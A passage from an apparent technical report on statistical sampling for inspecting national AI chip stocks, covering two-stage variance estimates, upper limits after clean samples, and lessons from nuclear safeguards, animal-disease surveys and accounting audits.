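Here S² is the variance of the true losses among the N sites, and Sᵢ² is the variance of the 0s and 1s among the chips at site i. The factor 1 − n/N is zero if inspectors visit every site, and 1 − m/M is zero if they check every chip. Inspectors sample each size class separately, so the national variance is the sum of the three classes' variances.

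Either stage of sampling can account for all of the variance. If someone empties one large site, the chips at any given site are either all missing or all present, so the standard error of 50,000 comes entirely from which sites are drawn. If someone instead takes 5,000 chips from each of the ten large sites, those sites all have the same loss, so the standard error of about 4,700 comes entirely from which chips are drawn.

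### The standard error of the 6,000

Inspectors don't know S² or Vᵢ, so they estimate them from the sample. For each size class they calculate

N²(1 − n/N)s²/n + (N/n) Σ vᵢ,

where s² is the variance of the estimated losses among the n visited sites, and vᵢ is the sample estimate of Vᵢ. The sum now covers only the visited sites, which may look like too little. But each t̂ᵢ already contains some error from the draw of chips, and that error increases s², so the formula has to add only the remainder. *Cluster Sampling* and the textbook chapter *Multistage sampling* both prove that the result is an unbiased estimate of the variance.

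The estimated losses at the five small sites are 200, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 40. The squared deviations, 160² for the site with missing chips and 40² for each of the other four, sum to 32,000. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives s² = 8,000, so the between-site term is 100² × 0.95 × 8,000/5 = 15,200,000.

Only one of the five sampled sites contributes to the within-site term. At that site, 20% of the checked chips are missing, so the sample variance of the 0s and 1s is 0.2 × 0.8 × 200/199, or about 0.161. This makes vᵢ about 1,000² × 0.8 × 0.161/200, or 643. Multiplying by N/n = 20 gives 12,864.

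| Size class | Between-site term | Within-site term |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 500,000 | 247,749 |
| Medium | 750,000 | 48,015 |
| Small | 15,200,000 | 12,864 |
| Total | 16,450,000 | 308,628 |

The estimated variance is 16,758,628, and its square root, the standard error, is about 4,094 chips, more than two thirds of the estimate of 6,000. Turning this into an interval takes some care, since 6,000 minus twice the standard error is negative. The small sites account for 91% of the variance, and all of that share is due to one site with 40 missing chips.

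The between-site term makes up 98% of the estimated variance. This slightly overstates the sites' share, because s² also includes some error from sampling chips within sites. When that error is counted as within-site variance, the within-site share is still only about 6%.

Checking more chips at each site would therefore barely reduce the standard error. Doubling the number from 200 to 400 would add 4,000 checks and lower the expected standard error only from 4,094 to about 4,030. Even if inspectors checked all 355,000 chips at the 20 sites, it would still be about 3,980. Visiting five more small sites and checking 200 chips at each would add only 1,000 checks and lower it to about 2,960. These projections are rough because they assume that losses at the unvisited sites resemble those in the sample, but the advantage of extra visits is large.

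The reason is that chips at the same site tend to be missing or present together. Statisticians measure this effect with the *design effect*, the variance of an estimate from a clustered sample divided by the variance from an equally large sample of individually drawn units. In an example from *Cluster Sampling*, a student estimates the average grade in a dormitory by asking everyone in five four-person suites, and the design effect is about 2.1. For the small sites, it is about 40. If inspectors had drawn 1,000 chips individually from all 100 small sites and found 40 missing, the standard error for small sites would have been about 620 instead of 3,900. The 1,000 clustered chips gave about as much information as 25 chips drawn individually.

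*Multistage sampling* also gives a formula for how many units to check at each site on a fixed budget:

√[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Here c₁ is the cost of a visit, c₂ is the cost of checking a chip, and ρ is the correlation between chips at the same site. The findings suggest a ρ of about 0.2 for small sites. If a visit costs as much as checking 400 chips, inspectors should check √(400 × 4) = 40 chips at each small site. The money they now spend on five small sites would then cover six and most of the cost of a seventh. But one depleted site is weak evidence for ρ, and a state can change ρ by choosing how to spread its removals, so inspectors shouldn't tune a later inspection too closely to this result.

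### Comparing sites in pairs

The formula for the between-site term works because every site in a class has the same chance of a visit. When the chances differ, inspectors need a more general formula that compares sites in pairs.

It uses the *joint inclusion probability* πᵢⱼ, the chance that sites i and j both enter the sample. Take two of the ten large sites, of which five are sampled. The first enters with probability 5/10. If it does, four places remain for the other nine sites, so the second enters with probability 4/9. The joint probability is 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, slightly less than 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because each site that enters leaves fewer places for the others.

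The *Sen-Yates-Grundy* estimator of the between-site term is

Σ [(πᵢπⱼ − πᵢⱼ)/πᵢⱼ] × (t̂ᵢ/πᵢ − t̂ⱼ/πⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of visited sites. It applies when the number of visits is fixed in advance. The quantity t̂ᵢ/πᵢ is what site i adds to the national estimate. If every site would add the same amount, it would not matter which ones the inspectors drew, and every term would be zero.

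For a pair of large sites, the factor in square brackets is (1/4 − 2/9)/(2/9) = 1/8. The site with missing chips adds 1,000 to the national estimate and the other four add nothing, so four pairs differ by 1,000 and the result is 4 × 1/8 × 1,000² = 500,000, as before. The same steps give 750,000 for the medium sites and 15,200,000 for the small ones. Pairs from different size classes contribute zero, because inspectors sample each class independently and πᵢⱼ equals πᵢπⱼ. Inspectors must still add the within-site term.

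Brewer and Donadio (2003), in *The High Entropy Variance of the Horvitz-Thompson Estimator*, say that this estimator usually performs better than the one Horvitz and Thompson proposed, but warn that it depends heavily on the joint probabilities. If some pairs of sites can never appear together, the estimated variance is too low on average. For example, if inspectors sorted the sites by region and took every tenth one, neighboring sites would never enter the same sample. If some joint probabilities are very small compared with πᵢπⱼ, the estimate becomes unstable.

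### When the joint probabilities are unknown

The joint probabilities are easy to calculate in the invented country. If inspectors instead gave every site its own chance of selection and drew without replacement, they might need a joint probability for any of the 11,175 pairs among the 150 sites. Strief and Meeden say in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that calculating joint probabilities can be impossible in practice.

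One solution is to repeat the draw many times on a computer and count how often each pair of units appears together. Rodman did this in *Forest Inventory* for an invented forest with 100 stands of trees, simulating 10,000 draws of 20 stands. He then simulated 100 surveys, and 91% of the 90% confidence intervals contained the true timber volume.

Chip inspectors could do the same, but would need more repetitions. A pair of small sites with a joint probability of 1/495, as in the invented country, would appear only about 20 times in 10,000 draws. A million draws would give about 2,000 appearances, enough to estimate the probability to within a few percent. Inspectors would have to publish the program so the state could confirm that it matched the real draw.

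Two older approximations avoid pairs altogether and use only each site's own probability. Hájek's is

[n/(n − 1)] × Σ (1 − πᵢ)(t̂ᵢ/πᵢ − A)²,

where A is an average of the t̂ᵢ/πᵢ that gives each site a weight of 1 − πᵢ. It measures how far each site's contribution lies from the average contribution, so no pair has to appear in the formula. The *Hartley-Rao* approximation has the same form but uses the simple average of the t̂ᵢ/πᵢ, and replaces 1 − πᵢ with

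1 − πᵢ − (sum of π over the visited sites)/n + (sum of π² over all sites)/n.

Both give exactly 16,450,000 in the invented country if inspectors apply them to each size class separately. Both reduce to the ordinary formula when every site in a class has the same chance of being selected, so this result doesn't test their accuracy.

Brewer and Donadio tested Hájek's approximation with unequal chances of selection. They drew samples of two from nine small datasets covering subjects such as crop acreage, city populations and timber. For each dataset, Hájek's estimate was on average within about 6% of the true variance, and their own version was within about 2%. Both depend on a draw without any pattern, so they don't suit a systematic draw from a sorted list.

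Diversion may be a harder case than crops, because a depleted site among complete ones is an extreme outlier, and Brewer and Donadio suspected that outliers had worsened the bias in some of their datasets. The large-sample results in Kott's *A Note on the Hartley-Rao Variance Estimator* (2005) suit a sample of around 50 units from a population of around 250. Kott says they have little relevance to samples of only a few units from each of several classes. The invented country's sample is of this kind, since its inspectors visit five, ten and five sites.

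The simplest option is to calculate the variance as if inspectors had drawn the sites with replacement. This drops the factor 1 − n/N and the within-site term, leaving N²s²/n for each size class. The three classes contribute 1,000,000, 1,000,000 and 16,000,000, so the standard error is √18,000,000, or about 4,243, which is 4% more than the 4,094 obtained with both included.

*Multistage sampling* recommends this shortcut when inspectors visit only a small share of the sites. Here they visit half of the large sites, so the shortcut overstates the variance for that class, but large sites contribute little to the total. The chapter also offers a version that keeps the factor 1 − n/N but drops the within-site term. That version gives about 4,056, which is slightly too low. For inspectors who don't know the joint probabilities, treating the sites as drawn with replacement is probably the best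 choice, because it needs no simulation and usually overstates the uncertainty rather than understating it.

### Why a clean sample gives a standard error of zero

Suppose the inspectors find all 4,000 sampled chips in place. Every yₖ in the sample is 0, so every t̂ᵢ and the national estimate are zero. The estimated losses do not vary between sites, so s² is zero, and the yₖ do not vary within any site, so every vᵢ is zero. The Sen-Yates-Grundy estimator, both approximations and the with-replacement shortcut therefore all give a standard error of zero.

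If inspectors check 0.4% of the stock and find no missing chips, the estimated national total and its standard error are both zero. This doesn't prove that the other 99.6% is complete, because inspectors estimate the standard error from the same sample, and a sample with no missing chips contains no information about how unevenly any missing ones are spread.

Suppose the state has emptied ten of the 100 small sites and taken 10,000 chips. Inspectors who visit five small sites at random have a 58% chance of missing all ten emptied ones. The true standard error is about 13,100 chips, but the inspectors could calculate it only if they knew about the ten sites.

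The variance formula is unbiased, but it can still give a standard error of zero when the sample misses a diversion. If a single large site has been emptied and half of the possible samples include it, the true variance is 50,000², or 2.5 billion. The formula gives a variance of 5 billion and a standard error of about 70,700 for samples that include the site, and zero for samples that miss it. These variance estimates average 2.5 billion, but inspectors see only one of them, and the reassuring zero comes from the samples that missed the diversion. Inspectors with a clean sample should therefore leave out the standard error and report an upper limit calculated from the probability of a clean sample.

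The same fault can affect part of an estimate. Suppose 20 small sites have each lost 200 chips, 4,000 in all. Inspectors have a 32% chance of drawing five small sites with no chips missing. If their findings at the large and medium sites stayed the same, they would estimate 2,000 missing chips with a standard error of about 1,240. This looks more precise than an estimate of 6,000 with a standard error of 4,094, but only because the small sites, the largest source of uncertainty, would no longer contribute to the standard error. Inspectors should therefore publish the findings for each size class and point out any class in which they found nothing missing, because that class adds nothing to the standard error, however few of its sites they visited.

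## The upper limit that a clean sample supports

A *clean sample*, one with no missing chips, can still give an upper limit on how many chips may be missing from the whole country. Inspectors calculate how likely a clean sample would be if 100 chips were missing, or 1,000, or 100,000. The upper limit is the largest number of missing chips for which that probability is at least 5%.

### Drawing chips directly from a national register

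The calculation is simplest if inspectors draw chips straight from a national list, without choosing sites first. Suppose they draw 4,000 of the invented country's 1,000,000 serial numbers and find every chip in place. If M chips are missing, the first chip drawn is present with probability (1,000,000 − M)/1,000,000. The second is then present with probability (999,999 − M)/999,999, and so on. Multiplying the 4,000 fractions gives the probability of a clean sample. It is called a *hypergeometric* probability, and the usual way to write it is

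C(N − M, n)/C(N, n),

where N is the number of listed chips, n is the number checked, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The probability of a clean sample is 5.003% if 747 chips are missing and 4.98% if 748 are missing, so the exact limit is 747 chips. Inspectors who report this limit after a clean sample are wrong only if more than 747 chips are missing, and in that case fewer than 5% of draws would be clean. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves the general result for a similar problem, bounding the number of relevant documents that a search has missed.

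A simpler formula treats the draws as independent, as if inspectors returned each serial number to the list before drawing the next. If a share p of the chips is missing, n checks all find chips in place with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 4,000 checks, p is 0.0749%, or about 749 chips. An inequality in *On Estimation of Finite Population Proportion* (Chen, 2018) implies that the formula slightly overstates the chance of a clean sample, so any error makes the limit too high.

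The even simpler *rule of three* approximates p as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 4,000, this gives 0.075%, or 750 chips.

The three answers differ more when inspectors check a large part of the list. If they check 200 of the 1,000 chips at a small site, the exact limit is 13 missing chips, while the rule of three gives 15. If they check all 1,000, the exact limit is zero and the rule of three still gives 3. The difference hardly matters for a national sample.

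Choosing the chips more cleverly would not greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose inspectors want a method that wrongly rules out a loss of 748 chips at most 5% of the time, and correctly rules it out at least 95% of the time when nothing is missing. A theorem by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari implies that any such method, even one that chooses each chip based on earlier results, needs at least 0.9 × 1,000,000/748, or about 1,200, checks on average when nothing is missing. A plain random draw needs about 4,000.

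### How many checks it takes to exclude a given loss

CNAS approached the problem from the other end. It took a loss of 10,000 chips out of 1,000,000 and asked how many checks would give 90% confidence of detecting it. One check misses the loss with probability 1 − 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.99, so n checks all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. Setting this to 0.1 gives

n = ln(0.1)/ln(0.99) = 229.1.

CNAS reports 229 checks for 90% confidence, although exceeding 90% takes 230. Repeating this every six months requires about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounds to one chip in 2,000. Reaching 95% confidence would take 299 checks in each period.

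The calculation assumes that every chip on the register is equally likely to be drawn. It makes no assumption about where the 10,000 chips went missing. Even if they all came from one building, they would still be 1% of the register, so each check would have a 1% chance of selecting one of them.

Checking trusted firms less often, as CNAS suggests, would weaken this result. Suppose trusted firms hold half of the stock and inspectors check their chips at a tenth of the rate for other firms. Only about 21 of the 229 checks would fall on trusted firms. If all 10,000 chips were missing from those firms, inspectors would notice only about a third of the time.

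The 229 checks are also too few if smugglers remove the chips gradually. CNAS would draw chips every two weeks, and its formula treats all 10,000 as missing at every draw. If smugglers removed them at a steady rate over the six months, only about half would be missing at a typical draw, and the chance of detection would be about 70%. Inspectors would reach 90% only if they kept checking after the six months ended.

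Nuclear inspectors use a close relative of this formula. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, sets the number of items to examine with

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

N is the number of items in the store, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and d is the number of items a diverter would have to take to obtain a given quantity of material. If inspectors examine n items, they overlook any one missing item with probability 1 − n/N, so they overlook all d with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. Suppose a store holds 500 cans of 2 kg each and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing the loss of 8 kg. A diverter would need four cans, so inspectors must examine 500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)), or 264, of them. For a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips out of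 1,000,000 are missing, the formula gives 231 checks, nearly the same as CNAS's figure.

To use the IAEA's formula, inspectors must decide what quantity matters, and assume that the items hold similar amounts and that the diverter takes whole items. The last two assumptions suit chips fairly well, since a diverter would take whole chips. If a government cared about computing power rather than the number of chips, d would be smaller for newer models, because a diverter would need fewer of them. Like CNAS's formula, the IAEA's assumes a uniform draw from one list, so it does not account for inspectors first choosing which buildings to enter.

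*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a similar formula in its proposal for detecting illegal training runs by inspecting chips for traces of them. It replaces the share of chips missing with the share that took part in the run and kept a record of it. Inspectors would need about 771 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a year-long run on 314 H100s among an owner's 100,000 chips. Shavit warns that several owners might each contribute a few chips, so an inspector who audited only one owner would see only a small part of the run. The remedy is to treat all owners as one large owner.

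Pooling clean samples from several operators gives a lower limit on the total number of missing chips than adding up a separate limit for each operator. Suppose ten operators hold 100,000 chips each, and inspectors check 400 chips per operator. Each clean sample gives a limit of 3/400 × 100,000 = 750 missing chips for that operator, and the ten limits add up to 7,500. Pooling the 4,000 clean checks gives a limit of about 750 for the whole country.

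### Seventy inspections a month

Grunewald's estimate of 70 inspections a month per million chips, or 420 over six months, is harder to interpret. It is meant to give a 95% probability of detecting "a random chip's diversion" within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often.

If each inspection checked one chip, the claim could not be about a single diverted chip, because 420 checks would have only a 0.042% chance of including it. Those checks would have at least a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 7,100 chips or more, which is similar to CNAS's result.

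An inspection appears to be a site visit, given its cost. Grunewald puts the total cost of inspections at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 for each of the 840 annual inspections, whereas CNAS expected checking a mailed-in chip to cost about $200, before fixed costs.

Suppose, then, that auditors make 420 visits in the invented country, with each visit's chance of going to a site proportional to its number of chips. They are almost certain to reach any given large site. They reach a given medium site with probability 1 − 0.99⁴²⁰, or 98.5%, and a given small site with probability 1 − 0.999⁴²⁰, or 34%. For a chip picked at random from the whole country, the chance that auditors visit its site is

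0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.985 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.93.

This is close to Grunewald's 95%, so that figure is plausible if auditors always notice a single missing chip when they visit. They would have to count everything at the site to do that, because the closer inspection of a few random chips would usually miss it. The figure also depends heavily on the missing chips being taken at random. A smuggler who chose to take them from a small site would face a 34% chance of a visit instead of 93%.

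### A clean two-stage sample

Belfield argues that random auditing "would probably be enough to catch evidence of diversion", because a data center for training leading models needs so many chips. This seems right when chips are drawn directly from a register. If 10,000 of 1,000,000 chips were missing, an inspector who checked 4,000 chips drawn this way would be practically certain to find at least one missing.

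The claim is much weaker if inspectors sample sites first. Suppose the state has obtained its 10,000 chips by emptying one medium site. Inspectors who visit 10 of the 40 medium sites have a 75% chance of missing the emptied one, even though they check 4,000 chips, 17 times as many as CNAS called for.

In a two-stage inspection, the chance of a clean sample depends on how many chips are missing and how the losses are arranged. The safe limit is therefore the largest loss that has at least a 5% chance of going undetected under some arrangement. The difference between arrangements is very large.

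Suppose first that every site has lost the same share of its chips. It then matters little which sites the inspectors visited, and their 4,000 checks are about as informative as 4,000 chips drawn from the register. The rule of three gives a limit of about 750 missing chips. (An exact calculation would lower this to about 720, because inspectors check a fifth of the chips at each small site they visit.)

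A state could hide slightly more chips by taking them evenly from the ten large sites and none from the others. Inspectors check only 1,000 of the 500,000 chips at those sites, so the limit is 3/1,000 × 500,000 = 1,500 chips.

Now suppose that the state can empty whole sites. Any visit to an emptied site reveals the diversion, so the state escapes only if inspectors visit none of them. The largest loss with at least a 5% chance of escaping consists of three large sites, one medium site and four small ones:

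| Emptied sites | Chips lost | Chance that inspectors visit none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 large | 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 | 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 0.0833 |
| 1 of 40 medium | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| 4 of 100 small | 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 | 95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × 92/97 = 0.812 |
| Total | 164,000 | 0.0833 × 0.75 × 0.812 = 0.051 |

Inspectors draw the three size classes independently, so the chances of escape in each class multiply. Emptying a fifth small site would lower the overall chance of escape to 0.048. Emptying a fourth large site would lower it to 0.024 even if the state left every other site alone. Other combinations give smaller totals. With two large sites, for example, the most the state can take is 145,000 chips, by also emptying four medium and five small sites. It could also take a few chips from sites it has not emptied, but this would add only about five to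 the total.

Inspectors should not work out a limit for each size class and add the three together. Calculated separately, the limits are three large sites, nine medium sites and 44 small ones, which would hold 284,000 chips in total. If all of these sites existed, the chance that inspectors would miss every one is about 1 in 4,500.

The same clean sample can support a limit of 750 chips or one of 164,000, depending on what the inspectors assume about the state's behavior. Without evidence that losses are spread out, they should use 164,000. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), smugglers may have brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, and a clean two-stage sample of this size could not have ruled out a loss in the lower part of that range.

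The design effect gives a quick explanation of the gap. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives it as D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of units checked in each cluster and ρ is again the correlation within a cluster. If sites are either full or empty, ρ is 1. With 200 checks per site, D is 200, so the 4,000 checks give only as much information as 20 chips drawn independently. Three divided by 20 is 15%, or 150,000 chips, which is roughly the correct upper limit.

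Stevenson says that ρ typically lies between 0 and 0.05 for diseases that don't spread between animals. At 0.05, the 4,000 checks would be equivalent to about 365 independent checks, and the upper limit would be about 8,200 chips. But no natural process keeps ρ low for diverted chips, and the state can set it to 1 by emptying buildings.

### The chance of a visit that each site needs

To rule out at 95% confidence that the state emptied a particular site, inspectors must have given that site at least a 95% chance of a visit. If its chance was lower, the state could have emptied it and escaped detection more than 5% of the time, however many chips inspectors checked at other sites.

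In the invented country, even a large site had only a 50% chance of a visit, so a clean sample cannot rule out that a single site of any size was emptied. Visiting nine of the ten large sites would not be enough, since each would have only a 90% chance of a visit. To rule this out, inspectors would need to visit all ten large sites, 39 of the 40 medium sites and 96 of the 100 small ones. (With 38 medium or 95 small sites, an emptied site of that size would have exactly a 5% chance of escaping a visit.) The total is 145 of the 150 sites, almost as many as the 148 they would have to visit to check 4,000 chips drawn directly from the national list.

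Checking more chips at the same sites doesn't lower the limit, which would stay at 164,000 even if inspectors counted all 355,000 chips at the 20 sites they visited. Inspectors could check just one chip at each site without raising the number of chips that a state could take by emptying whole sites. They make the other 199 checks at each site to find partial losses.

Some sites may have no chance of a visit, for instance because the state has declared them military secrets. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can give a useful limit for these sites. Their proof compares two countries that are identical except for one large closed site, which is full in the first country and empty in the second. Inspectors get the same findings in both, so they must report the same limit. To hold in the second country, that limit has to include all 50,000 chips missing from the closed site.

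Inspectors can either add the closed site's full stock to their limit or say that the limit covers only the sites that were open to them. Veterinary researchers took the second approach in *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a study of a sheep and goat virus in Georgia and Armenia. They excluded unsampled areas from their calculation and warned that the results applied only to the areas sampled.

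### Visiting more sites, or different ones

Inspectors can lower the limit without extra travel by shifting visits toward large sites. One way is to make 20 independent draws, selecting each site with probability proportional to its number of chips. If the state has emptied sites that held a share x of the stock, each draw misses them with probability 1 − x, and all 20 miss them with probability (1 − x)²⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives x = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%, or about 139,000 chips. The limit is the same whether these chips came from a few large sites or many small ones. The main attraction of this design is that the state can't hide the same number of chips more safely by choosing which sites to empty.

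Independent draws sometimes select the same large site twice and waste a visit. Inspectors could instead visit all ten large sites and use the other ten visits for eight medium sites and two small ones. The state's best choice would then be to empty nine medium sites and 30 small ones, and the limit would fall to 120,000.

| Visits | Sites visited | Largest loss from emptied sites with at least a 5% chance of escaping |
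|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 large, 10 medium, 5 small | 164,000 |
| 20 | Drawn in proportion to size, repeats allowed | 139,000 |
| 20 | 10 large, 8 medium, 2 small | 120,000 |
| 25 | 10 large, 10 medium, 5 small | 90,000 |
| 50 | 10 large, 20 medium, 20 small | 40,000 |

Adding five large-site visits to the original plan lowers the limit from 164,000 to 90,000. For this purpose, large sites are a much better use of the five visits than small sites, although extra visits to small sites did more to reduce the standard error of the 6,000 estimate. Inspectors have to plan for both results because they don't know in advance whether they will find anything. If they are mainly worried about a large hidden diversion, visiting all the large sites seems the better choice.

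A second inspection also helps, provided that inspectors make a new random draw and that the same chips are missing both times. If a diversion has a 0.226 chance of escaping detection in one inspection, its chance of escaping both is 0.226², or about 0.051. Two clean inspections of the original kind would lower the limit to 74,000 chips, the contents of one large, two medium and four small sites. A single clean inspection of 40 different sites (ten large, 20 medium and ten small) would lower it further, to 40,000, because inspectors would not visit any site twice.

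### Capping the loss at each site

The limit of 164,000 assumes that an unvisited site could be empty. If inspectors have independent evidence that no site has lost more than a tenth of its chips, the limit falls to about 16,400.

This works because 200 checks can detect the loss of a tenth of a site's chips almost as reliably as the loss of all of them. If a tenth are missing, the chance that all 200 checked chips are in place is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. The state's best plan is therefore still to take chips from three large sites, one medium site and four small ones, and its chance of escaping detection is still 0.051. But it can take only a tenth as many chips, which is 0.1 × 164,000 = 16,400.

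When the cap is much lower, the upper limit no longer falls in proportion to it. If no site can have lost more than 1% of its chips, a visit to a depleted site has about a 13% chance of finding nothing wrong. The state can then risk taking chips from more sites. It could take 1% from four large sites and one medium site, a total of 2,100 chips, and still have a 5% chance of escaping detection. A proportional cut would have given a limit of 1,640 chips.

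The cap has to hold at every site, including those that inspectors did not visit, and it has to rest on evidence that the state cannot falsify. An operator's inventory records would not be enough, because the operator could empty a hall and keep listing its contents. Remote video might show that a hall is not empty, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

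A more promising source of evidence is a delay-based location check. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 km away. If 45,000 of the 50,000 chips listed at a large site reply this quickly, and each proves its identity, at most 5,000 of the listed chips are more than 150 km from the server. Inspectors could run this check at all 150 sites without visiting them.

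The delay limits how far away a chip can be but doesn't show which building it is in. The method could therefore cap the number of chips taken abroad more convincingly than the number moved across town. Avellar and Grunewald also note that it gives little information about uninstalled chips in transit or in a warehouse. A site with many uninstalled chips would need a higher cap or a visit.

Inspectors should also allow for the chance that the cap is wrong. If they put that chance at 2%, they have 3% left for an unlucky draw, because the two must add up to no more than 5%. At 3%, the state could have taken chips from three large, three medium and two small sites, which together hold 182,000 chips. The limit with a 10% cap would then be 18,200 chips instead of 16,400.

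### How surveys for animal disease handle two levels

Animal-health officials face much the same problem when they want to show that a country is free of a disease. They visit a random sample of herds, test a random sample of animals in each, and find no infection. They then calculate how likely the survey was to detect the disease if it had been present. The two-level formula is

h = 1 − (1 − s × p)^m

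S = 1 − (1 − h × q)^k.

In the first line, s is the chance that the test recognizes an infected animal, p is the share of animals infected in an infected herd, m is the number of animals tested in that herd, and h is the chance that a visit to an infected herd detects the infection. In the second line, q is the share of herds infected, k is the number of herds visited, and S is the chance that the whole survey finds at least one infected animal. For chips, herds become sites and infected animals become missing chips.

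The European Food Safety Authority's *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* has a worked example of the second line. It assumes that 3.5% of herds are infected, that the test's sensitivity is 80%, and that officials test all eligible animals in each chosen herd. For 95% confidence, they need ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.8 × 0.035) = 105.5 herds, which the report rounds up to 106.

Officials choose the values of p and q before the survey. These assumptions are called *design prevalences*. As *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan* explains for surveys in India, the 95% is the probability of at least one positive result if the disease is present at or above the design prevalence. A survey can easily miss a disease that has infected fewer herds, or fewer animals in each herd, than officials assumed.

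Officials often have some basis for choosing p, because a contagious disease tends to spread once it enters a herd. In planning a cattle tuberculosis survey, *Epidemiological situation of bovine and bubaline tuberculosis in the state of Pará* assumed that 20% of the animals in an infected herd would be infected. With a test that detects 80% of infected animals, testing 20 animals per herd would detect about 97% of infected herds. If only 2% of the animals in an infected herd were infected, the same testing would detect about 28% of infected herds.

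Missing chips don't infect the chips beside them, so inspectors have no similar reason to assume that a depleted site has lost at least 20% of its stock. They have no reason to assume a minimum number of depleted sites either. A state that knew the inspectors' design prevalences could take many chips from slightly fewer sites than the survey was designed to detect. Inspectors should therefore calculate the limit for every combination of p and q that the state could choose, and report the largest.

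Differences in site size cause another difficulty. Suppose inspectors draw 20 of the 150 sites with equal chances, find nothing missing, and assume that a depleted site has lost 10% of its chips. A visit would almost always detect such a loss, so h is practically 1. An exact calculation shows that there could be up to 19 depleted sites and still be at least a 5% chance that the sample misses them all. If these were small sites, the loss would be 1,900 chips. If they were the ten large sites and nine medium ones, it would be 59,000. A limit on the number of depleted sites therefore only loosely limits the number of missing chips unless inspectors also account for which sites could be depleted.

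The formula above is an approximation for large herds. Cameron and Baldock published a more exact formula in 1998, which Stevenson describes. It uses the hypergeometric distribution, so it suits herds in which officials test a large share of the animals, and it allows for tests that miss infected animals or wrongly flag healthy ones. *Seroprevalence and potential risk factors of contagious bovine pleuropneumonia* applied it to cattle in Angola, assuming that 13% of the animals in a herd carried antibodies. According to Stevenson, a two-stage calculation with an imperfect test needs the number of herds, the number of animals in each, both design prevalences, the test's sensitivity, and the desired chance of detection at each level. Chip inspectors would know the first two from the declaration, but would have to assume or measure the rest.

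Animal-health officials can also use evidence from earlier surveys. *A stochastic simulation model to determine the sample size*, on a cattle herpesvirus, simulates how many herds are likely to have become infected since the last survey and uses this to calculate the probability, f, that the country is still below the permitted level of infection. For an overall confidence of γ, the next survey needs a confidence of only (γ − f)/(1 − f). If f is 80% and γ is 95%, this is 0.15/0.2, or 75%.

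If chip inspectors accepted the same starting point, the clean sample would only have to rule out losses with less than a 25% chance of escaping detection. Their upper limit would fall from 164,000 chips to 72,000 without another visit. But that starting point seems hard to justify for diversion, because a state that has just passed an inspection can start emptying sites as soon as the inspectors leave, whereas officials can estimate how quickly a virus arrives through known routes.

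## Confidence bounds when a few chips are missing

The inspectors' estimate of 6,000 missing chips has a standard error of about 4,094. The usual way to turn these two numbers into a 95% confidence interval is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors:

6,000 ± 1.96 × 4,094 = −2,024 to 14,024.

The lower end of the interval is impossible, because inspectors have already found 47 chips missing. Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, point out that the standard interval for a small share "may perversely include negative values". The upper end is also unreliable, and it is more dangerous because it looks plausible.

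The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. It gives the right interval if the estimates from repeated draws would form a bell curve and the standard error would be about the same each time. Neither condition holds when losses are rare and clustered and inspectors visit only a few sites.

Inspectors who need only one end of the interval use 1.645 standard errors instead, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on that side. Their 95% upper bound is 6,000 + 1.645 × 4,094, or about 12,700 chips. The bounds in the rest of this section are one-sided unless stated otherwise.

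### Why the normal interval misses too often

Suppose 20 of the 100 small sites have each lost 200 chips and no other chips are missing, so the true total is 4,000. Inspectors visit five small sites, and for simplicity we assume they measure the loss at each one exactly. Their estimate of the total then depends only on how many of the five sampled sites have lost chips.

| Depleted sites drawn | Chance | Estimate | 95% normal interval | Contains 4,000? |
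|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 0 | 0 to 0 | No |
| 1 | 42% | 4,000 | −3,600 to 11,600 | Yes |
| 2 | 21% | 8,000 | −1,400 to 17,400 | Yes |
| 3 | 5% | 12,000 | 2,600 to 21,400 | Yes |
| 4 or 5 | 0.5% | 16,000 or 20,000 | Entirely above 4,000 | No |

The 95% interval contains the true total in only about 68% of draws. When it misses, the upper end is nearly always too low, because the draws that give the lowest estimate also give the smallest standard error. More visits would help, since inspectors who visited 20 small sites would miss all the depleted ones in fewer than 1% of draws.

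Auditors faced the same problem decades ago, because most entries in a company's accounts are correct and a few are badly wrong. In *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations*, a 1975 monograph from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), Neter and Loebbecke measured how often the standard intervals fail. They took four real sets of accounts and made versions of each in which between 0.5% and 30% of the entries were wrong. From each version they drew 600 random samples of 100 entries and another 600 of 200, then counted how many of the intervals contained the true total error.

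The table shows results for the *difference estimator* with samples of 100, as reprinted in *Statistical Methods in Auditing* (Swinamer 1996). This estimator scales up the average error in the sample, much as chip inspectors scale up losses. The intervals should have contained the true error 95.4% of the time.

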